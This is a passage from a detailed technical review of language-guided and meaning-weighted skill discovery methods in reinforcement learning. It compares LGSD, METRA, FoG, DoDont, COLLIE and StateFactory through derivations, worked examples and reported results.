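However, their analysis leaves out ε because it is small. With ε at 0.001, each step within the limit can offset at most 0.001 of the excess from other steps. A step with a squared length of 1.5 exceeds the limit by 0.5, so it takes at least 500 compliant steps to offset it. Once λ has settled, the excess can't average more than 0.001 per transition, so the constraint is much closer to a limit on every pair than the simplified analysis suggests. Zheng and colleagues plot the spread of the values but don't report the share above 1, so it is hard to tell how serious the violations were.

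They also replaced METRA's loss for φ with a contrastive one, similar to the loss that trains sentence-embedding models, and the robot still covered as much ground. So strict enforcement does not seem to matter much for METRA on Ant. Later papers have largely kept the original approach. Park, Oh and colleagues and Luan and colleagues, for example, still write the limit for every adjacent pair and train with one λ.

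For LGSD the cap is essential, because its limits differ from one transition to the next. Without the cap, φ would maximise

E[(φ(s′) − φ(s))·z] + λ·E[d_lang(s, s′)] − λ·E[‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖²].

Without the cap, no individual language distance could influence how φ changes, because the middle term does not contain φ. Language would affect only the average length of a step, through λ, and the method would be METRA on a different scale. The cap removes steps that are well within their limit from the penalty and keeps those that exceed it. The language distance affects which states φ separates only through this selection. The value of ε therefore matters more in LGSD than in METRA, but it is missing from the paper.

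Rounding causes a problem for this mechanism. As the cube slides in the earlier example, its description changes only about once every thirty steps, so the limit is zero for 29 steps and positive for one. But φ is a neural network that reads the full state, including the cube's exact position, and the outputs of such networks tend to change smoothly. Suppose the new description is 0.04 from the old one, ε is 0.001 and φ moves by the same amount at every step. Under the pseudocode's rule, the violations offset the credit when each step has a length of about 0.006, because 29 × 0.006² is roughly 0.001. The total over thirty steps is then about 0.18, almost as much as the single jump of 0.2 that strict enforcement would allow. If the rule used plain lengths instead of squared ones, the two would balance at a total of only 0.001.

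Squaring thus makes the penalty for small violations very small, which lets φ smooth out the jumps that rounding creates. The same leniency applies to movements that change no description, such as a swing of the arm. An arm could earn a little reward for these, so the prompt does not exclude them completely. The text's rule would exclude them much more strictly, but φ would have to learn an abrupt jump at the edge of every cell.

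### From a described goal to a skill

After training, a user who wants the cube in a particular place has to find a z that puts it there. METRA does this with φ. For a current state s and a goal state g, it selects

z = (φ(g) − φ(s)) / ‖φ(g) − φ(s)‖,

the direction from one to the other. This requires a complete goal state. Someone who wants the cube at (0.3, 0.2) can give its position but probably doesn't know where the gripper should end up.

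Rho and colleagues therefore train the network ψ to map the embedding of a description to a skill. (Their derivation also uses ψ for the unrelated function called h above.) For each stored transition, ψ receives the embedding of the description of s and predicts the z that the policy was following. The loss is the mean squared error between the predicted and actual z. The user can later write "The object is located at [0.3, 0.2]", and the program embeds the sentence, applies ψ and passes the resulting z to the policy.

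When several skills lead to the same description, the output that minimizes mean squared error is their average. If (1, 0) and (0, 1) take the cube through the same spot equally often, ψ will give (0.5, 0.5) for that spot, and this third skill may miss it. ψ also doesn't take the current state as input. If the cube always started to the left of the goal in training but now starts to the right, METRA's formula can give a skill that moves it left, while ψ will still give the skill that used to push it right.

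A skill that reaches the goal may not stop there either. Doubling z doubles every reward in an episode without changing which behaviour earns the most, so the policy has little reason to push the cube further for a long z than for a short one. The length of z therefore does little to specify where to stop. Zheng and colleagues raise overshooting as a problem in their tests, and they measure the share of time an agent spends at the goal instead of whether it ever gets there.

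The user's wording can also differ from the training descriptions, for example by using "The object is located at". ψ could learn to ignore such differences if the training descriptions varied enough.

Because ψ is trained, it can learn which components of the embedding encode the coordinates, as the probes of Wallace and colleagues did for single numbers. An agent could therefore reach described goals accurately even if its language distance barely changed with the cube's position.

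## What agents learned with the language distance

Rho and colleagues tested this way of selecting a skill from a sentence on six target positions for the cube. They described each target in a sentence, ran the skill that ψ selected and plotted the cube's path. In all six plots, the arm pushes the cube to its target without further training, and an appendix shows the Ant robot walking to goals given in the same way. They report no success rate or average error, so it is unclear how well the method works for other targets. The plots are also weak evidence about the language distance, because ψ learns directly from the embeddings. The distance matters earlier, when the agent learns its skills, and the other experiments concern that stage.

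### Keeping to one half of the plane

To see whether a prompt can restrict the skills, Rho and colleagues trained the Ant four times, with separate prompts for north, south, east and west. They did the same with the arm and cube. For each trained agent, they drew 150 random skill vectors and plotted where the robot walked or the cube went. The Ant's paths spread across the intended half of the plane and stayed within it. The arm also pushed the cube into the intended half, but the cube didn't reach some parts of it.

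Their explanation is that a walking robot can use the same gait everywhere because the ground doesn't change, while an arm that pushes a cube a long way has to change where and how hard it presses. This is plausible, and the difficulty would remain with any other distance measure.

The Ant's success does not depend on language. Luan and colleagues set a similar task, Ant North, and used no language model. In one version they wrote a rule by hand that gives movement in the south a low weight in the reward. They scored the robot by adding one point for each northern square it visited, each one unit wide, and subtracting one for each southern square. The hand-written rule scored 1,381 on average over five runs. Another version inferred the weights from 40 labelled clips of 20 steps each, and scored 1,333. With only 10 labelled clips the average fell to 801 and varied widely between runs. (A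 program that knew the boundary supplied the labels, standing in for a person.)

These scores can't be compared with LGSD's plots, since Luan and colleagues used a different simulator and did not run LGSD. But they show that an agent can learn to stay in the north from a rule or a few dozen labels indicating which half to avoid. LGSD's prompt supplies the same information. Its advantage is that a user who can't program could still change "northern" to "eastern".

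### Pushing a distant cube

In the hardest test, the cube starts as far from the arm as the set-up allows. After training, Rho and colleagues sampled 200 skills and measured how far each moved the cube. They also divided the table into one-centimetre squares and counted how many the cube visited across all the skills. The second measure is needed because 200 skills that all pushed the cube half a metre along the same line would score well on distance but cover only about 50 squares.

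LGSD's skills moved the cube further on average than those of any of the five baselines. They also covered more squares with less training. The results come from four training runs per method.

This is the strongest result in the paper. It reduces the earlier concern that the arm would have little to gain after a first nudge, since in the experiment the arm kept pushing. Real embeddings may be more sensitive to coordinates than the invented ones. Or even a small reward might be enough, because almost nothing else earns a reward once the cube has left the origin.

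The result also doesn't require the embeddings to represent distances across the table. LGSD limits latent distances only between adjacent states, so φ can build a map of the table from single steps, as long as crossing each border between cells adds some language distance. φ can then place a cube that has crossed ten borders in a line further out than one that has crossed two, even if the embedding for "0.3" is no closer to that for "0.4" than to that for "0.9".

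It is less clear that LGSD did better because of language. Its prompt selected the variables that its distance would measure, and the baselines had no such help. LSD, for example, measured Euclidean distance over all 16 numbers. Rho and colleagues write that they used no human prior knowledge to select parts of the state. That is true of the inputs, since every method received the full observations, but not of LGSD's distance.

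The instruction for the first stage may have mattered even more. Until the cube moves, the description gives the cube's distance from the gripper, so LGSD can reward the arm for reaching towards a cube it has never touched. The baselines had no signal directing them to the cube and had to find it by moving about. The arm also starts as far from the cube as possible, which makes the task hard for the baselines but helps LGSD, because the arm can change the described distance only by moving closer.

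LSD's original results on pushing objects showed that information of this kind can also help a method that uses no language. Restricting the distance to the object's state, as LSD's designers did, might not be enough here, because the arm would receive no reward before first contact. But a programmer could add the gripper's distance as a first stage, as the prompt does. The paper's appendix lists training settings only for LGSD, so it is hard to judge how carefully the baselines were tuned for a task new to them.

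### Two goal tasks for the Ant

Rho and colleagues also tested whether the Ant's skills are useful for later tasks. They took the skills from five training runs and trained a second controller to choose among them. In AntSingleGoal, a goal appears at random in a square 100 units wide centred on the origin, and the robot earns a reward of 1 for coming within 3 units of it. In AntMultiGoal, the robot has to reach four goals in turn, each worth 1. Each new goal appears within 7.5 units of the robot's position along each axis.

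Rho and colleagues report that LGSD outperforms the baselines in locomotion as well as manipulation, but the locomotion result is hard to interpret for the same reason. Both locomotion tasks depend on the robot's position on the floor, and the researchers ask the language model for that position in the only Ant prompt printed in the paper. If the prompt for the goal tasks was similar, LGSD trained its skills on the part of the state that the test would use, while the baselines spread theirs over all 39 numbers.

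Another human choice in the set-up is to end an episode as soon as the robot's torso drops below 0.31 metres. This is a default of the simulator's Ant environment, but METRA's version of the tasks lacked it. Rho and colleagues believe the rule encourages the robot to walk instead of roll, and they say agents often roll when they try to maximise every dimension of their state. Most people would call walking and rolling very different behaviours, but a distance between sentences about position can't capture the difference, so the set-up had to rely on a height threshold to make this distinction.

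### What the latent paths show

The most direct evidence about the geometry comes from six episodes of the arm, each with a different random skill. For each episode, Rho and colleagues plot the real paths of the gripper and the cube beside the path that φ assigns in the latent space. An arrow shows the skill vector z, and numbers mark the time steps. The latent path runs roughly along the arrow. Its points are further apart when the cube moves, and it stops lengthening when the cube is still. Rho and colleagues conclude that the language distance is a meaningful proxy for semantic distance.

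The path's agreement with the arrow can't support this conclusion, because training rewards latent movement in the direction of z. The path should follow the arrow whenever training succeeds, regardless of which distance sets the limit.

The latent path's stalling looks more relevant, but much of it follows from the prompt. When the cube rests after the first push, the description doesn't change, so φ can barely separate the states. If the prompt had asked for the gripper's position instead, the path would have lengthened as the arm waved and stalled when it held still. By the same reasoning, waving would then count as meaningful.

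The period before contact is a better test, because the description then changes as the gripper approaches the cube. Nothing in the prompt would explain a stall in the latent path during this period. If the path does stall, one possible reason is that the embedding model barely responds to the changing number, so the language distance misses a change that the prompt's writer wanted it to include. Another is that φ uses its three dimensions for the cube's movements because they offer more reward. The remark about a stationary cube does not distinguish between the periods before and after contact.

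The plots are still a useful check on the implementation. Rounding and the single multiplier could have let φ stretch the latent path while the description stayed the same. If that had happened on a large scale, waving would have lengthened the path, so the constraint seems to work reasonably well in these six episodes.

But a distance computed from the cube's coordinates alone should produce the same pattern. Showing that the language distance tracks meaning would require cases where the two distances disagree, and an independent measure of which is right. The paper has no human ratings of how different two states are and reports no correlation between language distance and any other measure, so its conclusion rests on what a reader can see in six plots.

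### Experiments that would separate the model from the prompt

Four changes to LGSD would show where its performance comes from. Each keeps the rest of the method the same.

| Control | Change | What equally good skills would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Plain numbers | Subtract the numbers that the description reports, and add a fixed distance when the template switches | The choice of variables explains the result |
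| Fixed program | Write the descriptions with a few lines of code, then embed them as before | The language model is unnecessary, though the embedding may help |
| Random codes | Give each distinct description a random vector in place of its embedding | It matters only whether the description changes |
| Open prompt | Supply all 16 numbers and let the model decide what to mention | The model can judge for itself what matters |

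The plain-numbers control is the most urgent because it removes language while keeping everything the prompt's writer knew. It should use only the numbers in the description, not the full state, because a control based on the full state could fail for reasons unrelated to language. On Ant North, when Luan and colleagues kept their human labels but replaced temporal distance with Euclidean distance over the full state, the score fell from 1,333 to 658.

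*Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) describes another way to give a baseline the same information. Its method trains skills to control particular state variables while limiting side effects on the others, and it works with methods that use a Lipschitz constraint, such as LSD. One could use it to train skills that control the cube's position and compare the results with LGSD's.

Replacing the sentence embeddings with random codes would test whether the embedding model matters. Random vectors with hundreds of components are almost at right angles to one another, so every change of description would have a cosine distance of about 1, whatever changed. The arm might still learn to push the cube, since crossing more cells would still add more distance. If it did as well with random codes as with LGSD, the meaning of the sentences would have contributed nothing to this task.

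Only the open prompt tests the hypothesis behind LGSD, that language models judge the significance of behaviour much as people do. With that prompt, the model would have to infer that the cube matters more than the angle of the gripper. A researcher should choose several wordings before training and report the results for all of them, because revising a prompt until the arm behaves well puts the researcher's own judgement back into it. The demonstration with edible objects would suit this control if the prompt did not name the edible ones. Current models are much stronger than the version of GPT-4 Turbo used in the original experiments, so a failure in 2024 would not show that current models would also fail.

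### How later work has used the idea

There seems to be no published independent replication of LGSD. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* cites LGSD but does not use it as a baseline. It classes LGSD's prompts, like expert demonstrations, videos and safety constraints, as fixed knowledge that a user supplies before training, and argues that methods relying on such knowledge can't adapt to unforeseen or changing environments. The focus of LGSD's prompt does shift from the gripper to the cube during an episode, but only because the prompt's writer foresaw that stage.

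LGSD's first author, Seungeun Rho, has since developed two methods that guide the agent without language. In *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery*, Rho, Trinh and colleagues (2025) used a simulated humanoid with 69 action dimensions. METRA made its head, arms and legs move independently and arbitrarily. The researchers write that LGSD also struggles to scale to such bodies because it gives only high-level guidance.

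Their method, RGSD, starts from 20 reference motions, such as walks, runs and punches. It trains an encoder to give each motion its own direction in a latent space. The agent then earns more reward as the encoding of its state points closer to the direction of the current skill vector. The agent imitates a reference motion when the vector matches that motion's direction, and produces new variations when the vector falls between directions. The humanoid learned to walk, run, sidestep and punch in several ways. Rho and colleagues compared RGSD with DIAYN, METRA and three imitation methods but not with LGSD, so they did not test their claim about LGSD's limits.

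*Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific reason for moving on from the language distance: obtaining descriptions throughout the explored states becomes increasingly impractical as the agent's dimensions multiply. How serious this is depends on the prompt. If a description had to report 69 joint angles, with 20 cells for each, there would be about 10⁹⁰ possible queries. An agent would visit only a minute fraction of these cells, but it would rarely return to the same one, so caching would save very few queries. A prompt that reports only the robot's position avoids this problem, but it leaves out the limbs, which are hard to coordinate and make a humanoid hard to train.

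GGSD, a new method, has agents play simple games such as sumo, air hockey and boxing against earlier versions of themselves. The agent learns five or six skills that help it win, and a person can later trigger each skill with a key. Like DIAYN, GGSD and RGSD train skills with mutual information, but they add guidance from another source. Neither uses a language distance to constrain a latent space.

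The GGSD paper uses the language distance again, to score the finished skills. Rho and colleagues record a five-second clip of each skill and have Gemini 3.6 Flash, a model that accepts video, describe it in words. An embedding model turns the descriptions into vectors, and the score is the average cosine distance over all pairs of skills. They compared GGSD with DIAYN, DADS and METRA, again without LGSD. GGSD scored about twice as high as the best of the three on Ant and on a humanoid, and 28 per cent higher on the arm.

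This version avoids some of the earlier problems by captioning a stretch of behaviour instead of a single state, as Rho and colleagues had suggested in the LGSD paper. For Ant and the humanoid, the prompt also doesn't specify what the model should describe, and typical captions describe the robot as "crawling forward" or "rotating in place". For the arm, the model has to name the region of the table that the arm moves over, so the arm's score mostly measures how many different regions appear in the captions.

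But the score depends on whether the model judges each skill meaningful, as well as on how diverse the skills are. If the model finds no clear meaning in a clip, or for Ant no useful task, it outputs "no semantic meaning", and every pair that includes the clip gets a distance of zero. Five skills form ten pairs, so one such clip sets four distances to zero and two clips set seven. If the other captions were equally varied, a method with one such clip would score 60 per cent of what a method with none would score, and a method with two would score 30 per cent. GGSD's twofold lead could therefore come largely from this rule. The paper does not report how many clips received the label.

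The score also has no baseline for differences in wording. Two clips of the same skill could receive different captions, and the distance between those captions would show how much of the score is due to phrasing. Rho and colleagues do not report that distance or compare the scores with human ratings. They had five people, including two authors, use GGSD's skills to steer the robots through mazes and push a cube, with an average success rate of at least 84 per cent on each task. The skills are evidently usable, but nobody tested the baselines' skills in the same way, so the trial can't show whether a higher language-distance score goes with skills that people find more distinct.

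## Weighting states by meaning in place of a language distance

LGSD uses meaning to limit how far apart φ may place two states. A rival design keeps METRA's temporal distance, under which a single step may cover at most one unit of latent space, and uses meaning to rate the states the agent passes through. The rating w multiplies the reward:

r = w · (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z.

A rating of 1 leaves METRA's reward unchanged, and a rating of 0 cancels it. If upright states are rated 1 and upside-down states 0, a robot can earn reward only by travelling upright. "Meaning" here refers to how desirable a state is, whereas in LGSD it refers to how much two states differ.

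An early version is DoDont, introduced in *Do's and Don'ts*. Its rating comes from a classifier that takes two successive video frames and estimates the probability that they show desired behaviour. With four videos of running and four of random movement, a simulated four-legged robot learned to run upright in more directions than the videos showed, whereas under METRA alone it mostly rolled. But the running videos came from a policy trained on the true reward for running, so someone still had to write that reward.

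### Ratings from a language model or an image model

FoG (Foundation model Guided), the method of Yang and colleagues, needs no videos. It multiplies METRA's reward by 1 if the agent reaches a desirable state s′ and by a smaller constant α otherwise. In most of the experiments, α is 0.

When the state is a list of numbers, Yang and colleagues describe the task and the state's components to ChatGPT or Claude and ask for a short Python function. For the simulated two-legged cheetah, they asked for a check on whether the robot has flipped over, and the model wrote a function that compares the angle of the robot's front tip with 90 degrees. (The printed function returns 1 for a flipped robot, so they presumably reversed it before use.) Rating a state then takes one comparison, with no further queries. The rule is as simple as those in LGSD's prompts, but the language model chose the variable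 and the threshold. In three training runs, they measured flip rates of 56, 56 and 83 per cent for METRA and zero for FoG.

For camera images, FoG uses CLIP, a model that embeds images and text in a common space. The user writes two phrases, such as "The simulated two-leg robot stands normally" and "The simulated two-leg robot flips over". The score function is then

f(s) = 1 if cos(E_s, E_good) > cos(E_s, E_bad), and α otherwise,

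where E_s is the embedding of the image and the other two are the embeddings of the phrases. In the image version of the cheetah task, METRA flipped in over 70 per cent of episodes. FoG flipped least of all the methods tested and covered about as much ground as METRA.

FoG uses only the order of the two cosines, so it avoids the scale problem of a language distance. Yang and colleagues also tried a graded score, exp(a)/(exp(a) + exp(b)), where a and b are the two cosines. It worked poorly, perhaps because good and bad states get similar scores. If the cosines are 0.25 and 0.22, the score is 0.507, and if they swap places it is 0.493, so the reward for a good state would be only 3 per cent larger than the reward for a bad one.

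Some of the baselines were at a disadvantage. DoDont flipped in more than 35 per cent of episodes, but its classifier had learned the colour of the floor instead of the robot's posture. The original DoDont experiments on posture avoided this by giving the classifier images with a plain floor. A hand-written rule did better than FoG in tests where the robot had to keep out of part of the plane, as expected when the rule is a single comparison.

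FoG is more useful for behaviour that is hard to define. The researchers asked for "twisted" postures on a simulated humanoid, then showed ten people randomly paired videos of FoG and METRA skills. The participants chose FoG's as more twisted 90 per cent of the time. In a variant where a string holds the humanoid upright, 70 per cent thought FoG's posture looked more like running. If each figure counts ten people's verdicts, guessing would produce 90 per cent or more about once in a hundred tries, but 70 per cent or more about once in six. METRA had received no instruction to twist or run. The ratings therefore show that CLIP can convey a request for a posture, at least in the first case. They do not measure whether people agree with a model about how different two states are.

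### Wrong scores and scores on their own

CLIP makes mistakes, so Yang and colleagues tested the effect of errors by randomly swapping 0 and 1 with probability b during training. The agent flipped more often as b rose, but the ground it covered fell only from 29 units to 26.7 at b = 0.5. They conclude that FoG tolerates some noise.

The averages explain this tolerance. With α at 0, a good state has an average rating of 1 − b and a bad state an average of b. Random errors therefore act like an α of b/(1 − b), which is 0.25 when b is 0.2. At b = 0.5 the rating carries no information, and the method reduces to METRA with half the reward. CLIP's real errors are more harmful because they don't average out. If CLIP misrates a particular posture, it does so every time, and the agent can learn to exploit that posture.

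They also trained an ordinary agent, without skills, on the graded scores alone, and it learned to hold static postures. They attribute this to noise in the scores, which fluctuated within episodes even when the overall trend was right. But perfectly accurate scores for single images could have a similar effect, because a robot frozen in mid-stride may look the same as one that is running. METRA's part of the reward gives the agent an incentive to move.

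The same reasoning favours multiplying the two parts over adding them. Adding the rating rewards the agent for every step it spends in a good state, even if it stands still. *Do's and Don'ts* compared the two methods on the cheetah, and none of the additive versions matched multiplication.

When the task was to keep a four-legged robot from flipping, multiplying by zero (α = 0) kept the robot close to its starting point, and it still flipped in a little under 20 per cent of episodes. Raising α to 0.1 eliminated the flips and let it explore. Given two requests together, to avoid flipping and to stay out of an area, the robot met only the first.

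Yang and colleagues criticise LGSD for querying a language model step by step, which takes a lot of computation, and for needing exact state values. The first criticism is fair, although LGSD's cache reduces the number of queries. FoG makes one query for numerical states, but for images it runs CLIP on every second frame and takes about 1.5 times as long as METRA. The need for exact state values is a limitation of LGSD as published more than of language distances in general, since vision-language models can describe images, as in Rahman and Xue's work on Frozen Lake. LGSD was not among FoG's six baselines, so the experiments don't show which method learns better skills.

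### Spreading a few human labels

COLLIE, the method of Luan and colleagues, gets its ratings from people while the agent is training. A person labels short clips of behaviour as bad (0), neutral (1) or good (2), and every state in a clip receives the clip's label. To rate all the other states, COLLIE needs a latent space in which neighbours are about equally desirable. Let g(s) be the label that a person would give to state s. The latent space is *semantically coherent* if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, for all states s₁ and s₂,

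‖φ(s₁) − φ(s₂)‖ ≤ δ implies P[g(s₁) = g(s₂)] ≥ 1 − ε.

One can make the chance that two states have different labels as small as one likes by considering only pairs that are close enough together.

COLLIE does not enforce this definition. Luan and colleagues note that successive states usually share a label, so they use METRA's constraint, which keeps successive states close together in the latent space. This doesn't ensure that states close together in the latent space share a label, as the definition requires. A φ that sent every state to the same point would satisfy the constraint but not the definition. The definition also can't hold exactly at a sharp border. Because φ is continuous, a robot a millimetre inside a forbidden area has almost the same latent position as one a millimetre outside, though their labels differ.

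Coherence in this sense also covers very little of what people mean by "semantic", because running and hopping are equivalent if a person likes both. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* instead uses labels that classify behaviour as, for example, running, walking or jumping, so they can separate two skills that a person likes equally.

To rate a state, COLLIE measures its latent distance to the nearest bad, neutral and good examples, d₀, d₁ and d₂, and computes

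w(s) = (exp(−d₁) + 2 exp(−d₂)) / (exp(−d₀) + exp(−d₁) + exp(−d₂)).

A state at distances of 3, 1 and 0.5 from the three kinds of example gets a rating of 1.54. Swapping the distances to the bad and good examples lowers the rating to 0.46. This method needs no extra network to learn the labels. Luan and colleagues prove that if the best possible classifier is wrong with probability P, choosing the label of the nearest example is wrong with probability at most 2P − 1.5P², or 0.185 when P = 0.1. However, the proof assumes an unlimited number of independently drawn labels, while COLLIE uses 40 labelled clips for most tasks and picks clips unlike those it already has.

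The table uses the same score as for Ant North, which is the number of acceptable squares visited minus the number of unacceptable ones, averaged over five runs. The DoDont column shows a version of DoDont that trains its classifier on data collected during training, as COLLIE does. The last column shows COLLIE with a hand-written rating.

| Task | METRA | DoDont | COLLIE | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
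| Ant, stay in the northern quarter | −1,426 | 1,307 | 1,333 | 1,381 |
| Ant, stay inside a circle | −1,247 | −428 | 362 | 621 |
| Ant, avoid four holes | 1,179 | 1,132 | 1,149 | 1,296 |
| Four-legged robot from images, stay north | −201 | 115 | 128 | 113 |
| Humanoid from images, avoid four holes | 22 | 76 | 81 | 75 |

COLLIE beats the trained classifier most clearly in the circle task. In several other rows, the two differ by less than the variation between runs. METRA scores highest of the unaided methods on the Ant task with holes because most of the ground there is safe, but only 75 per cent of the squares it visited were acceptable, compared with 91 per cent for COLLIE. Replacing multiplication with addition in that task cut COLLIE's score from 1,149 to 354.

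A program again labelled the clips in place of a person. When people labelled them in the circle task, the score was 361, compared with 362 with the program. These people saw plots of the robot's path and had a description of the task, so they were applying a stated rule. The result shows that COLLIE can use labels from people, but it doesn't show whether COLLIE captures their own sense of what matters.

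RGSD gets its meaning from its reference motions, before exploration starts. In tests where a humanoid had to reach a goal while walking backwards, the RGSD agent took a long detour to keep its back to a goal that had appeared in front of it, while the baseline agents often turned and walked forwards. Rho and colleagues also tried to build RGSD on METRA and found that METRA conflicts with repetitive motion. After a full stride, a walker's pose relative to its own body is the same as before, so METRA's reward for the stride adds up to zero. Including the walker's position in the state makes the reward positive again, but then the agent can earn it by travelling in different directions, whatever its style of movement. In their later paper on GGSD, they add that the reference motions largely determine which skills RGSD finds, and that a varied set takes substantial resources to prepare.

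### Is a rating the same as a distance?

DoDont, FoG and COLLIE all connect their ratings to the limit on latent distances. *Do's and Don'ts* starts from the limit ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ w and derives the weighted reward from it. Yang and colleagues argue in the other direction, from the weighted reward to the limit, and call the two forms equivalent, while Luan and colleagues call them nearly equivalent. If the two forms were equivalent, FoG would be LGSD with a different distance.

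A rating lacks the basic properties of a distance. FoG's rating depends only on the state reached, so the "distance" from an upright state to itself is 1. With α at 0, the distance from upright to upside down is 0, but the distance back is 1. A rating can still serve as a limit, because the CSD proof allows any non-negative function, but it can force φ to merge positions that are far apart. Suppose the Ant robot has a rating of 1 in the north and 0 in the south. A step into the south then has a limit of zero, so φ must put all southern positions at one point, together with every northern position from which the robot can step across the border. Two northern positions 100 metres apart could therefore coincide. With the weighted reward, METRA's φ can keep them apart.

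The derivations replace φ(s) with w(s)φ′(s), where φ′ is a rescaled latent function. Written out in full, the change over one step is

φ(s′) − φ(s) = w(s)(φ′(s′) − φ′(s)) + (w(s′) − w(s))φ′(s′).

The weighted reward keeps the first term and drops the second, which is zero for every φ′ only if the rating doesn't change. Luan and colleagues acknowledge that this is approximate and assume that w is continuous, so that it changes little between adjacent states. But even a small change in w can matter, because the dropped term multiplies it by φ′(s′), which grows as the agent moves away from the latent origin. Suppose φ′ has one dimension and goes from 10 to 11 while w falls from 1 to 0.9. The weighted reward is 1, but the exact change is 0.9 × 11 − 1 × 10 = −0.1.

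The other two derivations have further problems. DoDont's divides φ(s) by a rating of two states, so the result is no longer a function of s alone. FoG's divides by f(s), which is 0 for every undesirable state in most of its experiments. A continuity argument wouldn't help, because the ratings jump between 0 and 1.

The two objectives differ most clearly on a round trip. The rewards along a closed loop cancel when the rating only limits latent distances, but may not cancel when the rating multiplies the reward. For example, a robot in a corridor could walk upright to the far end, roll back upside down without losing reward, and then collect the same reward again. On open ground it would earn more by walking on, so this loophole matters mainly where space is limited.

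*Do's and Don'ts* trained a four-legged robot both ways. With the rating as a distance, the robot's running score fell at first, and it took a long time to stand up again. The paper attributes this to the delay while φ learns the limits, before the policy can benefit from them. That may be correct, but a difference between the objectives could also contribute. The experiments still support the weighted reward as a method, whatever its relation to distances.

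### What each design can express

A score can mark a state as undesirable, which a language distance can't do directly. LGSD can reward a robot for flipping over because the description changes from "the robot is upright" to "the robot is upside down". A prompt could give all upside-down states the same description, so that moving around upside down earns no reward, but the flip would still change the description. FoG with α set to 0 gives no reward for the step that turns the robot over.

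Unlike a score for single states, a language distance can specify which changes count. In the task with the arm and cube, a score could be 1 whenever the cube has left its starting point. After one nudge, every state would score 1, and the arm could again earn reward by waving. LGSD's prompt removes most of that reward by leaving the gripper out of the description. DoDont's classifier falls between a single-state score and a language distance because it rates a pair of states. It could in principle give a high rating only when the cube moves during a step, but it would need videos that teach this distinction.

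The two designs could be combined. COLLIE's general formula sets the limit at w(x)·d(x,y), where d can be any distance, including a language distance. The prompt would then determine which changes count, and the rating would determine where they are desirable. None of these papers tries this. The simplest version would keep LGSD's limit and multiply only the reward by w, because new human labels would then not change the limit on φ.

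## Whether text distances follow task progress and reward

Rho and colleagues did not compare their language distance with rewards, and skill discovery gives little chance to do so because it has no task. Other researchers use distances between texts to train or guide agents on tasks with known outcomes. Their results help show whether states with similar descriptions tend to lead to similar rewards.

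### Two pairs that a text distance gets wrong

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for leaving a locked room, and γ is 0.9. Two possible descriptions of its state are:

- "The door is locked and the key is on this side of it."
- "The door is locked and the key is on the far side of it."

The descriptions differ only in saying "this side" or "the far side". If the key is on the robot's side, the robot can pick it up, unlock the door and walk out. The reward comes at the third step, so the value is 0.9², or 0.81. If the key is on the far side, the robot can never leave, so the value is 0.

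Suppose two descriptions both place the robot at the door with the key in its gripper. One also lists a piano, two armchairs and a rug, and the other lists a sink, a fridge and a stack of boxes. Most of the words differ, but every action has the same consequences for leaving, so the bisimulation distance between the two states is zero.

An embedding model would have to give a lot of weight to "this" and "far" and none to the words for furniture to get both pairs right. No fixed model could do that for every task, because the piano would matter if the task were to move it. So a text distance can follow reward only if the description has already been tailored to the task, or if the tasks rarely produce such pairs.

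### Scoring progress by similarity to a goal

StateFactory, the method that splits a description into objects and attributes, fits the description to the task. Shen and colleagues use it to estimate how close an agent is to finishing:

1. A language model lists the relevant objects in the current state, with their attributes.
2. It turns the instruction into a goal state in the same format. For "put a hot potato on the dining table", the goal is a potato with the temperature "hot" and the location "on the dining table".
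3. For each object in the goal, the program finds the best match in the current state. The score of a match is the cosine similarity of the two names, multiplied by the average similarity of the attribute values.
4. The average of these scores over all the objects in the goal is the predicted progress.

Suppose the potato is hot but still in the gripper. With invented similarities of 1 for the name, 1 for the temperature and 0.3 for the location, the score is 1 × (1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.65. The opposites "cold" and "hot" could easily have a similarity of 0.6, so the score might have been 0.45 while the potato was cold. Heating it would then add only 0.2.

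To test the method, Shen and colleagues collected 2,454 runs from five text environments covering household tasks, science experiments, online shopping, block stacking and text adventures. Half are successful expert runs with up to three random steps added at each end, and the other half consist of random actions. The "true" reward at step t is t/T in an expert run of T steps and 0 at every step of a random run.

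This reward counts steps, so the benchmark tests whether text similarity agrees with temporal distance along one route to the goal. In the potato task, the true reward is 0.33 when the agent picks up the potato, 0.50 when it reaches the microwave and 0.67 when it has heated the potato. Walking to the microwave doesn't change the potato, so there is no reason to expect a similarity score to rise at that step.

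The error measure is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2),

where ρ is the correlation between predicted and true rewards. D is 0 for a perfect correlation, about 0.71 for no correlation and 1 if the predictions run exactly the wrong way.

| Method | Error over all five environments |
|---|---|
| Critic trained on other data | 0.738 |
| Reward model trained on one environment | 0.476 to 0.597 |
| Clock (progress rises equally at every step) | 0.540 |
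| Language model asked to judge progress | 0.322 |
| StateFactory | 0.297 |
| Reward model trained on all five environments | 0.282 |

StateFactory had an error of 0.297 without training on the benchmark, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.82. Models trained on one environment did well there, but their error rose by an average of 138 per cent in the others. Asking a language model to judge progress directly gave a lower error than StateFactory for stacking blocks (0.363 against 0.427) and text adventures (0.115 against 0.201), so similarity is not consistently better than direct judgement.

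The scores may be weaker evidence of following progress than they seem. The formula is undefined for a random run alone, because correlation requires a reward that varies. Shen and colleagues presumably scored each expert run together with its random partner. If so, the clock would have an error of 0.55 for a pair of six-step runs, close to the 0.54 they report. But a predictor that gave 1 throughout every expert run and 0 throughout every random run would have an error of 0.30, about the same as StateFactory's, without following progress within a run. Separate results for the expert runs would show how much of StateFactory's accuracy comes from following progress.

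For stacking blocks, the similarity between the raw observation text and the goal had an error of 0.88, which corresponds to a correlation of −0.55 with the true reward, so similarity tended to be lower where the reward was higher. Separating objects and attributes reduced the error to 0.43, a correlation of 0.63. Text distance in the same environment can therefore be useful or misleading, depending on how the descriptions are written.

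Shen and colleagues also tried five embedding models. To test how well each one captured the facts, they gave it a description such as "The apple is sliced", a paraphrase, and a sentence that contradicted the description or concerned another object. The model passed if it placed the paraphrase closer to the description than the other sentence was.

| Embedding model | Share passed | Error, stacking blocks | Error, all environments |
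|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| nli-distilroberta-base-v2 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
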